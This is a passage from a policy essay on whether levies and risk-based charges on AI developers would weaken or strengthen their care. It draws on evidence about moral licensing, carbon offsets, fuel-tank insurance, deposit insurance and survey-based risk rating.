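A levy carries even less blame than the fine in Haifa. The day-care centres called their charge a fine and imposed it only on parents who had broken a rule, whereas a levy would fall on every developer above a certain size, including the most careful. Managers would hardly feel accused by a bill that all their competitors also receive, so they could more easily think of the levy as an ordinary cost of business.

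Haifa parents paid for each late afternoon, but a developer that pays a flat levy owes nothing extra for a reckless release, so the levy is harder to see as the price of any particular decision. But people can treat a flat payment like a subscription that entitles them to as much as they like. Something similar may have happened in Haifa after the centres cancelled the fine, if parents still thought of the teacher's time as a service but now got it for free. A charge for each model released would look more like a purchase, and so would Frazier's proposed Superfund, which would bill developers for attacks traced to their models.

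The day-care contract also did not specify any consequence for being late, so parents could easily assume the fine was the only one. A law that creates a levy can state that paying is no defence in court, that judges must ignore the payment when they set damages, and that regulators can still stop a release. New York's act shows that a government can charge developers and leave their other legal duties in place. These provisions would cost almost nothing and would directly address the fear that developers might treat the levy as the full price of doing harm.

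A developer's finance department would pay the levy, but the objection to releasing a dangerous model might come from an engineer who has never seen the bill and may not feel they have paid for anything. The chief executive, who has to make the decision, could still use the levy to justify the release, and so could a public relations team answering journalists. A developer that had paid for hospital defences might also feel it had earned moral credit, which is a separate reason it might take less care.

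None of these studies tested a charge that careful and careless organisations both owe, so any estimate of how a levy would change attitudes is partly a guess. The effect is probably small if the levy is flat, goes to a public fund and leaves every other duty in force. It could be much larger if developers pay for each model, politicians describe the money as payment for the damage, and there are few other laws to remind developers that causing harm is wrong. Without those laws, developers also have fewer legal penalties to fear, so their care depends more on conscience, which a price might weaken.

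Repealing the levy might not make developers careful again. In Haifa, parents were still coming late four weeks after the fine ended, and in the second study they came late even more often after the fine was removed than while it was in force. A legislature would therefore do better to put the other duties in the same law as the levy than to add them later if developers become careless.

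## Whether paying for safety elsewhere makes firms less careful

Managers whose company gives money to protect hospitals may feel that they have done their share of good and can relax. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for this tendency to feel freer to do something worse after a good deed. It differs from treating a charge as a price. The Haifa parents who paid for arriving late may have felt that they had bought the teacher's time, but they had no reason to be proud of paying. Moral licensing depends on pride in the good deed, and it can spread to matters unrelated to the payment. Managers who feel good about a gift to hospitals might become less careful about cyberattacks, but also about privacy or the treatment of staff.

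It's also reasonable to expect that paying would make firms more careful. Kuper and Bott point out in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019) that, according to several well-known theories, people try to behave consistently. One of these theories is that people work out what they care about partly by watching what they do. If so, managers who had just paid to defend hospitals would conclude that they care about hospitals, and would be more reluctant to release a model that endangers hospitals.

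### The effect on individuals

In experiments by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), people who had written about their own good qualities gave less to charity and cooperated less. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in total. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, so a typical person in the licensing groups behaved worse than about 62% of people in the comparison groups.

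That figure is probably too high. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weaker results often went unpublished. The studies also averaged only about 81 participants. A two-group experiment needs more than 320 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. A much smaller experiment will usually find a significant result only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

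In *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the Sachdeva experiments with 105 students, 150 students and 940 online workers, and found no licensing in any of the three. Kuper and Bott corrected the combined evidence for publication bias using two methods. The first, based on the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, gave an effect of −0.05, or essentially nothing. The second, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

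Licensing may depend on whether people are being observed. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 when participants were observed but only 0.13 when they were not. Moderate evidence of licensing under observation remained after they corrected for publication bias. So a good deed may license worse behaviour more by protecting people's reputations than by easing their consciences.

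The type of later behaviour also seems to matter. In a newer meta-analysis, Ferguson (2024) found a reliable effect (0.25) only when people went on to do something bad, not when they failed to do more good. Releasing a dangerous model is doing something bad, so this result is not reassuring.

An invented example shows what effects of this size could mean for developers. Suppose many developers would each lose $100 million overall by delaying a dangerous model, as in the earlier example, and each waits only if its managers would give up at least that much to avoid arming attackers. The amount managers would give up is normally distributed, with an average of $150 million and a standard deviation of $50 million, so about 16% of developers release the model. If a good deed lowered every developer's figure by 0.18 standard deviations, or $9 million, about 21% would release it. If it lowered the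 figure by 0.65 standard deviations, about 36% would. Even a small effect could therefore matter, but most developers would make the same decision as before.

These are still experiments on individuals, mostly with low stakes, whereas many people have a say in whether a company releases a model.

### Companies that do good and then do harm

In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong looked for licensing in companies. They reasoned that responsible conduct earns a company's leaders moral credits, which let them treat people less ethically later. According to a summary by Sean Nealon of the University of California, they found that companies with a record of responsible behaviour were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

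The study usefully examines real corporate conduct, but it did not randomly assign companies to do good. A famous brand may give more to charity and also attract more reports of wrongdoing because journalists watch it closely. Companies may also do good to make up for past harm, a pattern that *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship* calls moral cleansing. A badly run company might have a scandal one year, make a large donation the next and have another scandal the year after. This would look like licensing even if the donation had changed nothing.

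List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they hired more than 1,500 people for a real job. According to Chicago Booth's magazine, the workers were online gig workers transcribing text, and the employer donated to the children's charity UNICEF. When the employer introduced the donation, 24% more workers shirked their main duties.

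This is good evidence that an employer's generosity can cause its workers to misbehave, at least in short online jobs. But those workers cheated the employer that had made the donation, whereas the worry about AI is that the company that gives will harm outsiders. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a tester who does a sloppy job because the company already does so much good.

Other evidence suggests that such a tester might work harder. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) surveyed full-time American workers, who said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good, apparently because they would feel worse about it. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than the actual behavior of List and Momeni's gig workers, but full-time staff probably resemble a developer's employees more closely.

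### Carbon offsets

A company that buys a carbon offset pays someone else to cut or absorb a tonne of greenhouse gas, and counts that tonne against its own emissions. Offsets are the closest parallel to a resilience fund, because the company pays for protection elsewhere while still deciding how much harm it causes.

Carbon offsets give households a similar option. In 2007, the Californian utility PG&E began offering to offset the emissions from its customers' electricity for a surcharge averaging $1.35 a month. *Does Absolution Promote Sin?* (Harding and Rapson, 2018) compared 748 households that joined with 13,449 that did not. Electricity use rose by 1–3% after a household joined, even though the surcharge had made electricity slightly more expensive. The increase seems to have been temporary, since the long-run estimate was 0.6% and not statistically significant.

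Harding and Rapson think the offset probably caused the increase, but they can't rule out that some households joined because they expected to use more electricity. Households had also cut their use by about 4% in the six months before joining, possibly in a temporary effort to save electricity that would have ended anyway.

Even if the offset caused the households to use more electricity, they may have had a reason other than feeling virtuous. Harding and Rapson show that someone who dislikes causing emissions would sensibly use more electricity once an offset cancelled the harm. A flat levy gives a developer no such reason to take more risk, because it doesn't cancel the extra harm from a reckless release.

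Studies of companies have produced conflicting results. The carbon-credit rating agency Sylvera found that companies that bought credits cut their emissions by 6.2% a year, compared with 3.4% for those that did not. But companies that care about the climate may both buy credits and cut emissions, so this doesn't show that buying credits helped. Stolz and Probst (2025) studied 89 companies in oil and gas, car manufacturing and aviation, which together used 24% of the voluntary credits retired in 2022. *Correlation or Causation?* (Lauer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found no significant relationship between the number of credits a company used and the change in its direct emissions since 2017. Most of the companies spent very little on credits compared with their total investment. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it covered so few companies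 and had no repeated measurements.

Stolz and Probst found signs that carbon credits competed with companies' own emissions cuts in a few cases. Shell, Eni and Inpex could use credits to meet their climate targets. At Delta Air Lines and easyJet, spending on credits took money away from reducing the airline's own emissions. An AI developer could have the same problem if it took its contribution to a resilience fund out of its safety team's budget. It could avoid this by treating the contribution as a tax.

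### When offsets lost their credibility

The best evidence on companies comes from a scandal over carbon offsets. In January 2023, *The Guardian*, *Die Zeit* and SourceMaterial published an investigation alleging severe weaknesses in rainforest credits, and some companies stopped using offsets. Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro (2026), in *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market*, compared these companies with those that continued. The two groups' direct emissions had followed similar paths before the scandal, but afterwards the companies that quit cut theirs by about 19% more.

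Companies might have quit because they were already planning to cut emissions. To account for this, Panizza and colleagues used the scandal's uneven effect on different types of credit. Companies that had relied on the worst-hit types were more likely to quit, and this presumably had little to do with their plans for their own emissions. Among companies that quit because their type of credit was hit hard, the estimated reduction was about 60%.

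These numbers look too large for the paper's explanation. The median company that quit had direct emissions of 38,100 tonnes, and the median number of credits retired was 1,257, so a company with those figures could have replaced every credit by cutting its own emissions by about 3%. Some companies were probably going to make larger cuts anyway. EasyJet, one of the paper's examples, had announced months before the investigation that it would stop offsetting and spend the money on newer aircraft and cleaner fuel.

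The other results are also mixed. Companies that used at least 70% fewer credits without quitting showed no significant change. Among companies that quit, total emissions, which include those from suppliers and customers, also didn't change significantly. An earlier draft reported a reduction of 12.7%, measured in emissions per dollar of revenue. The study is reasonable evidence that access to offsets can weaken a company's own efforts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

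Panizza and colleagues call the effect moral licensing, but their explanation doesn't require anyone to feel virtuous. A company that has promised to keep its net emissions below some level can cut its own emissions or buy credits, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Carbon Offsets*. After a ratings agency downgraded companies on their environmental and social record, those that would have found it expensive to cut their own emissions used more offsets instead.

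A resilience fund could create the same temptation if regulators let developers count contributions towards a safety requirement. Suppose the firm in the running example must keep expected harm at or below $80 million. It can do this by spending $40 million on safety, at a total cost to itself of $72 million. But suppose regulators would also accept $20 million of safety spending plus a $2 million donation, because they believe the donation prevents $40 million of harm. This option would cost the firm $70 million in total, so it donates. If the donation actually prevents only $10 million of harm, expected harm is $110 million, which is $30 million above the limit.

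A legislature can stop developers from substituting payments into resilience funds for their own precautions by excluding those payments from any assessment of whether a model is safe enough to release. This matters for levies as well as gifts, because a company can make that substitution even if it takes no pride in paying.

### Gifts and compulsory payments

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme is an example of a voluntary gift. The foundation said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, a note by its chair, Bret Taylor, that it expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year. It had already committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience together. Because the money is voluntary and publicly announced, people at OpenAI could take pride in it and outsiders could give the company credit. None of the studies described here tested licensing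 in an AI developer, so they can't show whether such gifts make OpenAI more or less careful.

A levy should earn a developer less moral credit than a gift. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared the two, but Harding and Rapson's reasoning supports it. In their account, the decision to join is what might change a household's behaviour, and a household that PG&E had enrolled and billed automatically would not have made that decision. So moral licensing is probably a weaker objection to a levy than to a voluntary fund. A levy might even reduce licensing if it replaced gifts that developers would otherwise have made.

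The cost of a gift may matter too. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites research in which good deeds that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led people to keep behaving well. By that logic, a small donation from a very rich company is more worrying than one that is a significant expense for the company. But Donnelly says researchers have a poor understanding of when each reaction occurs, and in their meta-analysis Blanken and colleagues found no evidence for most of the conditions theorists had proposed.

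Developers could still earn some credit from a levy by paying more than they owe or advertising what their money has bought. If licensing is strongest when others are watching, as Rotella and colleagues found, the fund could reduce it by keeping contributors' names off the equipment and services it pays for, such as a hospital's new firewall.

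## Charging riskier firms more: results from other industries

In the running example, a levy that was lower when an incident was less likely made the firm more careful, but the official who set it knew how likely an incident was at each level of safety spending. In practice, insurers and governments have to estimate a firm's risk, either from its past losses or from features that seem to predict future losses.

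### Past losses and warning signs

Charging firms based on their past losses is called experience rating. One example is workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees injured at work. In the United States, a large employer's premium usually rises if its workers claim more than is normal for the industry. Suppose a $100,000 claim adds $10,000 a year to a factory's premium for three years. The factory then effectively pays $30,000 of the claim, so it would save money by preventing the injury for less than that.

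Experience rating bases an employer's premium on its past claims, so the insurer doesn't need to know how factories prevent injuries. The owner might buy a machine guard, slow down the production line or replace a bad supervisor, and any of these will lower the premium if it reduces injuries. But the owner can also lower the premium by persuading injured workers not to claim, which may cost almost nothing. So a fall in claims after experience rating begins doesn't show that workplaces have become safer, unless injuries also fall in records that employers can't influence, such as those from hospitals.

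Experience rating works poorly for rare losses. If a careless delivery company has 40 crashes a year and a careful one of the same size has 20, an insurer can tell them apart within a year or so. But if the loss is a disaster with a 4% chance each year at a careless firm and 2% at a careful one, the careless firm still has a 66% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 82% for the careful one. The insurer has learned very little, and the disaster may happen before it learns more.

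The alternative is to charge for features that predict losses, such as old wiring in a building. The insurer can do this before anything has gone wrong, and an owner who rewires the building pays less straight away. But owners get no credit for precautions the insurer doesn't ask about, and they can adopt a precaution in name only, as a shop might if it got a discount for a burglar alarm that nobody switches on.

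The insurer also has to know which features matter, and it usually learns this from past losses, which can include other firms' losses. This method can therefore work for a firm that has never had an accident, but it doesn't easily work for a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

The closest test of a flat public fund against risk-based insurance comes from American petrol stations. Their underground tanks corrode, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate anyone it harmed. Private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up public funds to cover these costs.

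Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when one state closed its fund for cleaning up leaks from fuel tanks. Owners typically paid these funds about $100 a year per tank, and the fee was the same for a rusting steel tank as for a new double-walled one. Most of the money came from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. The funds required owners to meet federal technical standards, but a federal official told the researchers that states often paid even when owners had not met them. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and refusing it would have delayed the clean-up.

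By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois could no longer pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to have private insurance from July 1995. Indiana had set a higher tax from the start and kept its fund unchanged. The study compares Michigan with these two neighbours, which had the same kind of fund, a similar climate and similar trends in the number of stations.

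Private insurers based premiums mainly on a tank's age and construction. In 2004, one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. This gave owners a reason to replace old tanks sooner. A station that replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks saved about $3,300 in premiums in the first year. Replacing them a year early cost about $2,700, mainly in interest. An Illinois owner faced a similar cost but saved nothing in fees, so it made sense to wait.

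The table shows the average number of leaks per 100 sites per year. The averages include sites that had closed, which is partly why the numbers fell so much in every state.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

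Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan therefore avoided about 3,200 leaks and $400 million in clean-up costs over eight years. They assume that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with a higher rate, so it might be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. In that case, Michigan avoided about 2,000 leaks, or about 1,600 when compared with Indiana instead of Illinois. Even on these lower figures, Michigan had about a quarter fewer leaks than it would have had with its old fund.

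Stations closed at almost the same rate in all three states, so Michigan's result did not come simply from more stations going out of business. About half of its extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. The rest came from stations that eventually closed, which in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks.

### Other explanations for the fall in leaks

Some owners may have stopped reporting leaks. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because failing to report a suspected leak could bring a penalty of $11,000 a day, the state inspected 30–40% of tanks each year, and buyers normally have the soil tested before purchasing a station. They add that an insured owner would want the insurer to pay for the clean-up.

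That last argument doesn't work for every leak. Private policies generally cover only leaks that began after a date stated in the contract, so an owner who discovered an older leak might have to pay for all of it. Under the public fund, the same owner had a good reason to report it. A US Environmental Protection Agency study of tank insurance (EPA 2011) says one insurer saw owners try to clean up leaks themselves until the costs soared, and by then it was usually too late to claim.

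Hidden leaks can't explain what owners did with their tanks, though. Among stations that stayed open, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed at about one in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. This is consistent with Michigan's owners replacing or removing old tanks to save on premiums.

Michigan might also have been catching up with Illinois. It started with nearly twice as many old tanks per station, so it had more to gain from federal rules that required owners in every state to protect old tanks against corrosion, replace them or close them by the end of 1998. This could explain why Michigan's leak rate fell to Illinois's level, but it less easily explains why the rate was then lower than Illinois's in most years.

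A change in the law is harder to rule out. According to Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013), reforms in 1995 and 1996 replaced strict liability for tank owners with liability based on who caused the contamination, and tied clean-up standards to the risk at each site. Either change could have affected how hard owners looked for leaks, and because only one state switched to private insurance, the comparison can't separate the effects of the reforms from those of the insurance. The evidence that risk-based insurance reduced leaks is good, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

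### What private insurers did differently

Michigan's change affected more than prices, because insurers could also refuse to cover a tank, which a state fund rarely did. In 1997, one of three insurers would not cover a typical 1975 system, which had bare steel tanks and no corrosion protection. The other two charged $3,800 and $5,610 a year for it, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a modern fibreglass system. An owner whom every insurer turned down had to upgrade or close, so a refusal worked more like a ban than a higher price.

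Past leaks affected premiums much less. The large insurer mentioned above raised an owner's premium by 10% after a leak, or 20% while the claim was still open. For a station paying $1,500 a year, a 10% surcharge is $150. Even over ten years, that would total $1,500, or about 1% of an average clean-up cost of $125,000. Michigan is therefore mostly a test of charging for visible features, and provides little evidence on whether experience rating works.

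It also doesn't show that insurers can replace inspectors, because Michigan kept inspecting, at about the same rate as Illinois and more often than Indiana. *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, nonetheless presents the comparison as private insurance against state inspection. The threat of inspection probably helped the insurers too, since it discouraged owners from hiding leaks.

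Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that a regulator can check whether a firm has insurance much more easily than whether it has taken every required precaution. They also argue that compulsory insurance helps with small judgment-proof firms, which couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause but still have to pay this year's premium.

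### Why Michigan went back to a public fund

Michigan created a new public fund at the end of 2014. The advisory board had recommended one the year before, arguing that private insurance was not the best way to provide predictable and reliable protection from leaks. Six of the board's nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which stood to gain from cheaper coverage.

The board cited the EPA's study, which found no sign that insurers were refusing claims excessively, but the EPA could not get proper data from them. The study also reported a 2009 survey in which 20 Michigan owners described what had happened to their claims. Insurers paid ten of the claims in full, paid three in part and refused seven. Only 62 of the 556 people who received the survey replied, and owners with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

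The board's concern was still reasonable. An insurer that refuses to pay after an owner breaks the rules gives other owners a reason to follow them, but the leaked fuel may stay in the ground while the insurer and the owner argue. The court cases the EPA reviewed took three to eight years. A state fund can pay quickly and with little dispute, which is better for the people who drink the water but gives owners less reason to prevent leaks.

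The new fund makes owners pay part of each claim, which is meant to keep some of that incentive. The Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015), a summary of the law, gives the owner's share as the first $50,000, or $15,000 for an owner with fewer than eight tanks who pays an annual fee of $500 per tank. If a clean-up costs $125,000, a large owner pays 40% of it and a small one 12%, so the incentive is weakest for the small owners who are most likely to be judgment-proof. The fund also rejects claims for leaks that owners caused by deliberately breaking the rules.

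Neither the annual fee nor the owner's share of a claim depends on the tank's age, so owners no longer save on premiums by replacing a tank early. By then Michigan had fewer tanks, under 19,000 in 2012, down from over 72,000 in 1991, and many of them were modern. Nationally, though, tanks are getting older, and the EPA (2024) estimates that about three-quarters of the 530,000 regulated tank systems will be at least 30 years old by 2032.

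### Premiums for insuring bank deposits

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails. For decades it charged every bank the same rate, as the state deposit funds of the 1910s had. In 1991, after a banking crisis, Congress told the FDIC to charge banks according to their chance of failing (Minneapolis Fed, *A brief history of reserves and premiums*). The first risk-based system began in 1993 (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*).

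The FDIC sorted banks into nine risk classes. According to the audit report *Consideration of Safety and Soundness Examination Results and Other Relevant Information* (2006), it looked first at a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected, and then mainly at inspection results, both of which predict failure. Experience rating, which charges firms based on their past losses, would make little sense here, since a bank usually fails only once.

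By the end of the 1990s, most banks paid no deposit insurance premiums. The FDIC charged only the small minority that had fallen short on capital or worried their supervisors. A bank could make riskier loans without paying a higher premium as long as it stayed in the safest class. The FDIC also had to set premiums to keep its insurance fund near a target of 1.25% of insured deposits. A fund that collects only enough to stay at a target will tend to charge least in good years, when banks may be making the loans that later go bad.

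A 2006 reform made nearly all banks liable for premiums again. From the start of 2007, the FDIC set rates of five to seven cents per $100 of domestic deposits for almost the whole industry. For a bank with $1 billion in deposits, the difference between those two rates is $200,000 a year. If the bank could earn an extra 1% by moving $100 million into riskier loans, it would gain $1 million, so the higher premium would hardly discourage it.

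Congress also gave credits to banks that had paid high premiums in the past, and these initially covered most banks' entire premiums for 2007. The credits still left banks some incentive to limit risk, because a riskier bank would use them up sooner. But managers probably give less attention to a charge when no money leaves the bank.

Premiums that rise more steeply with risk seem to have made banks safer. *Insurance pricing distortions and moral hazard* examines a period when the FDIC changed premiums for some banks earlier than for others, so otherwise similar banks temporarily stood to save different amounts by being safe. Banks that could save more were more likely to become safer, or to stay safe if they already were.

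The same study found that banks also responded with regulatory arbitrage, exploiting differences between rules to pay less without necessarily becoming safer. This is a common problem when a charge depends on a firm's category. The study's main finding still stands, but a government can't assume that every bank paying less has reduced its risk.

### When a charge moves the risk somewhere else

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, several European countries charged banks for a single kind of risk by putting a levy on their borrowing. A bank that relies heavily on borrowed money can fail after quite a small loss, so governments hoped the levy would lead banks to use more equity, the money that belongs to their shareholders.

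Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2013), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, found that the levies led banks to borrow less but also to buy riskier assets. Total risk fell among banks with plenty of capital, because the reduced borrowing outweighed the riskier assets. Among banks with little capital, the two effects cancelled out exactly. The published version concludes that any fall in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability.

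Banks were also facing new capital rules at the time, which could have had similar effects. In slides about the study, Devereux and colleagues report that the results held after they allowed for these rules and for events that affected particular regions or sizes of bank. They also found that banks' equity rose relative to their assets because the banks added equity, not just because they sold assets.

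The two changes can cancel out. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in assets and €5 billion in equity, so a 5% fall in the value of its assets would wipe it out. Its assets typically rise or fall by about 2% a year, so it fails only if it has a loss at least 2.5 times the typical movement. In response to the levy, it increases its equity to €8 billion. It is now much safer, because it could survive a loss almost four times the typical movement. But if it then switches to assets that typically move by 3.2% a year, a loss 2.5 times the typical movement would again wipe it out, and its chance of failing would be roughly what it was before the levy.

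The bank might make that switch to protect its shareholders' returns. If it earns €1 billion a year, shareholders get 20% on €5 billion of equity but only 12.5% on €8 billion. To get back to 20%, it has to earn €1.6 billion from the same amount of assets, and assets that pay more are usually riskier.

Fuel tank owners don't profit from leaks, so an owner who has replaced an old tank isn't tempted to risk a spill in some other way. Banks, however, make money by taking risks. If a government charges for one kind of risk, a bank can try to make up the lost profit with another kind that the government doesn't charge for or can't see. Charging for both would help, but governments chose to charge for borrowing partly because it is easier to measure than the riskiness of a bank's loans.

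Charging by risk can also make a weak firm weaker. Britain's Pension Protection Fund, which pays pensions when an employer goes bankrupt, could charge more to employers that have put too little money into their pension schemes. *Financial Risks and the Pension Protection Fund* (2011) warns that this could easily make severe losses more likely. An employer with an underfunded scheme may already be investing heavily in shares, in the hope that high returns will fill the gap. A higher premium would leave it with less money to put into the scheme, and so with more reason to make risky investments.

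### When risk-based charges work

Risk-based charges have worked best where losses were common enough for insurers to learn from. Before Michigan switched to them, about one in fifteen of its tank sites had a leak each year. Insurers also had engineering studies. One, which covered several hundred sites in California, found that more than three-quarters of the leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. An insurer that charged more for old tanks was therefore charging for something that predicted leaks.

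The insurers could also check the precautions they rewarded with lower premiums. A tank's age and construction are on record, and an owner can't install a double-walled tank just for an inspection. Careful maintenance is harder to observe, so some insurers encouraged owners to use particular outside companies for maintenance and leak detection, which meant the insurers didn't have to rely on the owners alone.

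Finally, the difference in premiums has to be large compared with the cost of being careful. The station with three 25-year-old tanks replaced them early because spending $2,700 saved it $3,300. If the insurer had halved all its premiums, the saving would have been only about $1,650 and the owner would have waited. The insurer would still have charged more for riskier tanks, but the higher charge would have had the same effect on that owner as a flat fee.

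## Whether AI developers can be charged by their risk

An insurer could look up the age of a petrol tank, and knew from past leaks that old tanks were more dangerous. AI developers are harder to rate because they have caused few severe losses and know far more about their models than any regulator does. The models also change quickly, so a rating based on last year's models may not reflect the risk of this year's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, lists reports on five models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

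### Why insurers avoid AI

American insurers are already trying to stop covering AI. In September 2026, the think tank CSIS reported in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but usually no more than $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

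Insurers can't tell what a typical AI claim will cost, since losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the amount of that settlement. They also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers usually spread their risk across unrelated claims. They often don't know which models a customer uses, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. When Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market, most answers reflected opinion rather than data.

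Only the last of these problems is serious for a resilience levy. An insurer has to pay claims, so it can go bankrupt if it underestimates the total or if all the claims arrive together. A fund that buys defences pays no claims, so to encourage care it only has to estimate the difference in risk between a careless developer and a careful one. Suppose an official in the running example put the chance of an incident at 16% without the extra safety work and 14% with it, when the real chances are 6% and 4%. The levy would be much too high, but the extra safety work would still save the firm $24 million.

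### How accurate a rating has to be

The official can also misjudge how much the extra safety spending reduces risk. With liability alone, the firm is $4 million better off spending $20 million on safety than $40 million, so the levy has to fall by more than $4 million to make the extra spending worthwhile. If the rating captures the whole drop in risk from 6% to 4%, the levy falls by $24 million. So the rating has to capture more than one-sixth of the true reduction.

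If officials rate the firm's risk at 6% before the extra work and 5.5% after it, the levy falls by $6 million and the firm does the work. If they rate it at 6% and 5.8%, the levy falls by only $2.4 million and the firm doesn't. Officials can overstate the difference by up to about 40% without pushing the firm into spending $60 million, which would be too much.

A levy based on risk can still give a firm enough reason to be careful even if the assessor often makes random mistakes. Suppose an assessor labels the firm either careless, with a levy of $72 million, or careful, with a levy of $48 million, and is wrong 40% of the time. The firm expects to pay $62.4 million if it is careless and $57.6 million if it is careful. Being careful therefore saves it an expected $4.8 million, just enough to justify the extra safety work.

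A government with an even worse assessor could charge more for each point of measured risk. If the rating captured only a tenth of the true difference, doubling the rate would raise the saving from $2.4 million to $4.8 million. The government could refund a fixed sum to every developer to keep the total bill down.

A firm that could adjust its spending in small steps would do only part of the extra work if the rating tracked its risk weakly. But such a rating can still be useful if its errors don't depend on what the firm does to influence them.

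### A fee based on expert estimates

The most detailed plan for rating AI developers by risk is a government indemnity programme that Trout proposed in 2024. It would cover disasters too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. Since a developer could not pay for such a disaster anyway, government cover would only slightly weaken its existing reason to be careful.

Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join. Trout measures size by effective computing power, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would first estimate how much damage various disasters would do. About once a year, it would survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. The answers would determine the scale of fees that developers pay for each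 training run until the next survey. Only developers who took part in the last survey could train a new frontier model.

For the first step, the agency could copy an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury invents an attack, such as a hijacked plane hitting data centres in Virginia, and makes insurers estimate their losses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit 2026). The programme costs $4–7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. It would help the agency estimate the size of the damage, but it would not show which developer was more likely to cause it.

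Trout would return the fees to the industry as money for safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more when many of them support the same one. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives the whole $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula directs public money to research that several developers need. However, a developer that secretly gave through five subsidiaries could collect the $20 million for a project of its own, and Trout says the scheme would need defences against such fraud.

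### Paying for honest answers

Experts may not put much effort into a government survey, and developers want the answers to be low. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Respondents earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a model of a certain size has more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Experts who have seen worrying test results assume that many others have seen them too, and predict that 40% will answer yes. Those who have seen nothing worrying predict that 15% will.

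A worried expert therefore expects 40 people to predict 40% and 60 people to predict 15%, an average of 25%. This expert expects "yes" to be 1.6 times as common as predicted. The table shows this calculation for both kinds of expert.

| Expert | Expected share answering yes | Expected average prediction | Actual share divided by prediction: yes | Actual share divided by prediction: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
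| Worried | 40% | 25% | **1.60** | 0.80 |
| Not worried | 15% | 18.75% | 0.80 | **1.05** |

Each expert expects to earn more by answering honestly. The full method uses the logarithms of these ratios and also pays experts for accurate predictions. Trout argues that the method would be cheaper than inspecting developers, and that it would let developers reveal what their secret information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

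### What the survey could get wrong

A developer also has to weigh the payment for honesty against the levy it could avoid by understating its risk. Suppose the firm in the running example is one of 100 respondents, and the government averages their estimates. If the firm privately believes its risk is 6% but answers 0%, the average falls by 0.06 percentage points and its levy falls by $720,000. To deter this, the scoring method would have to make the false answer cost the firm more than $720,000.

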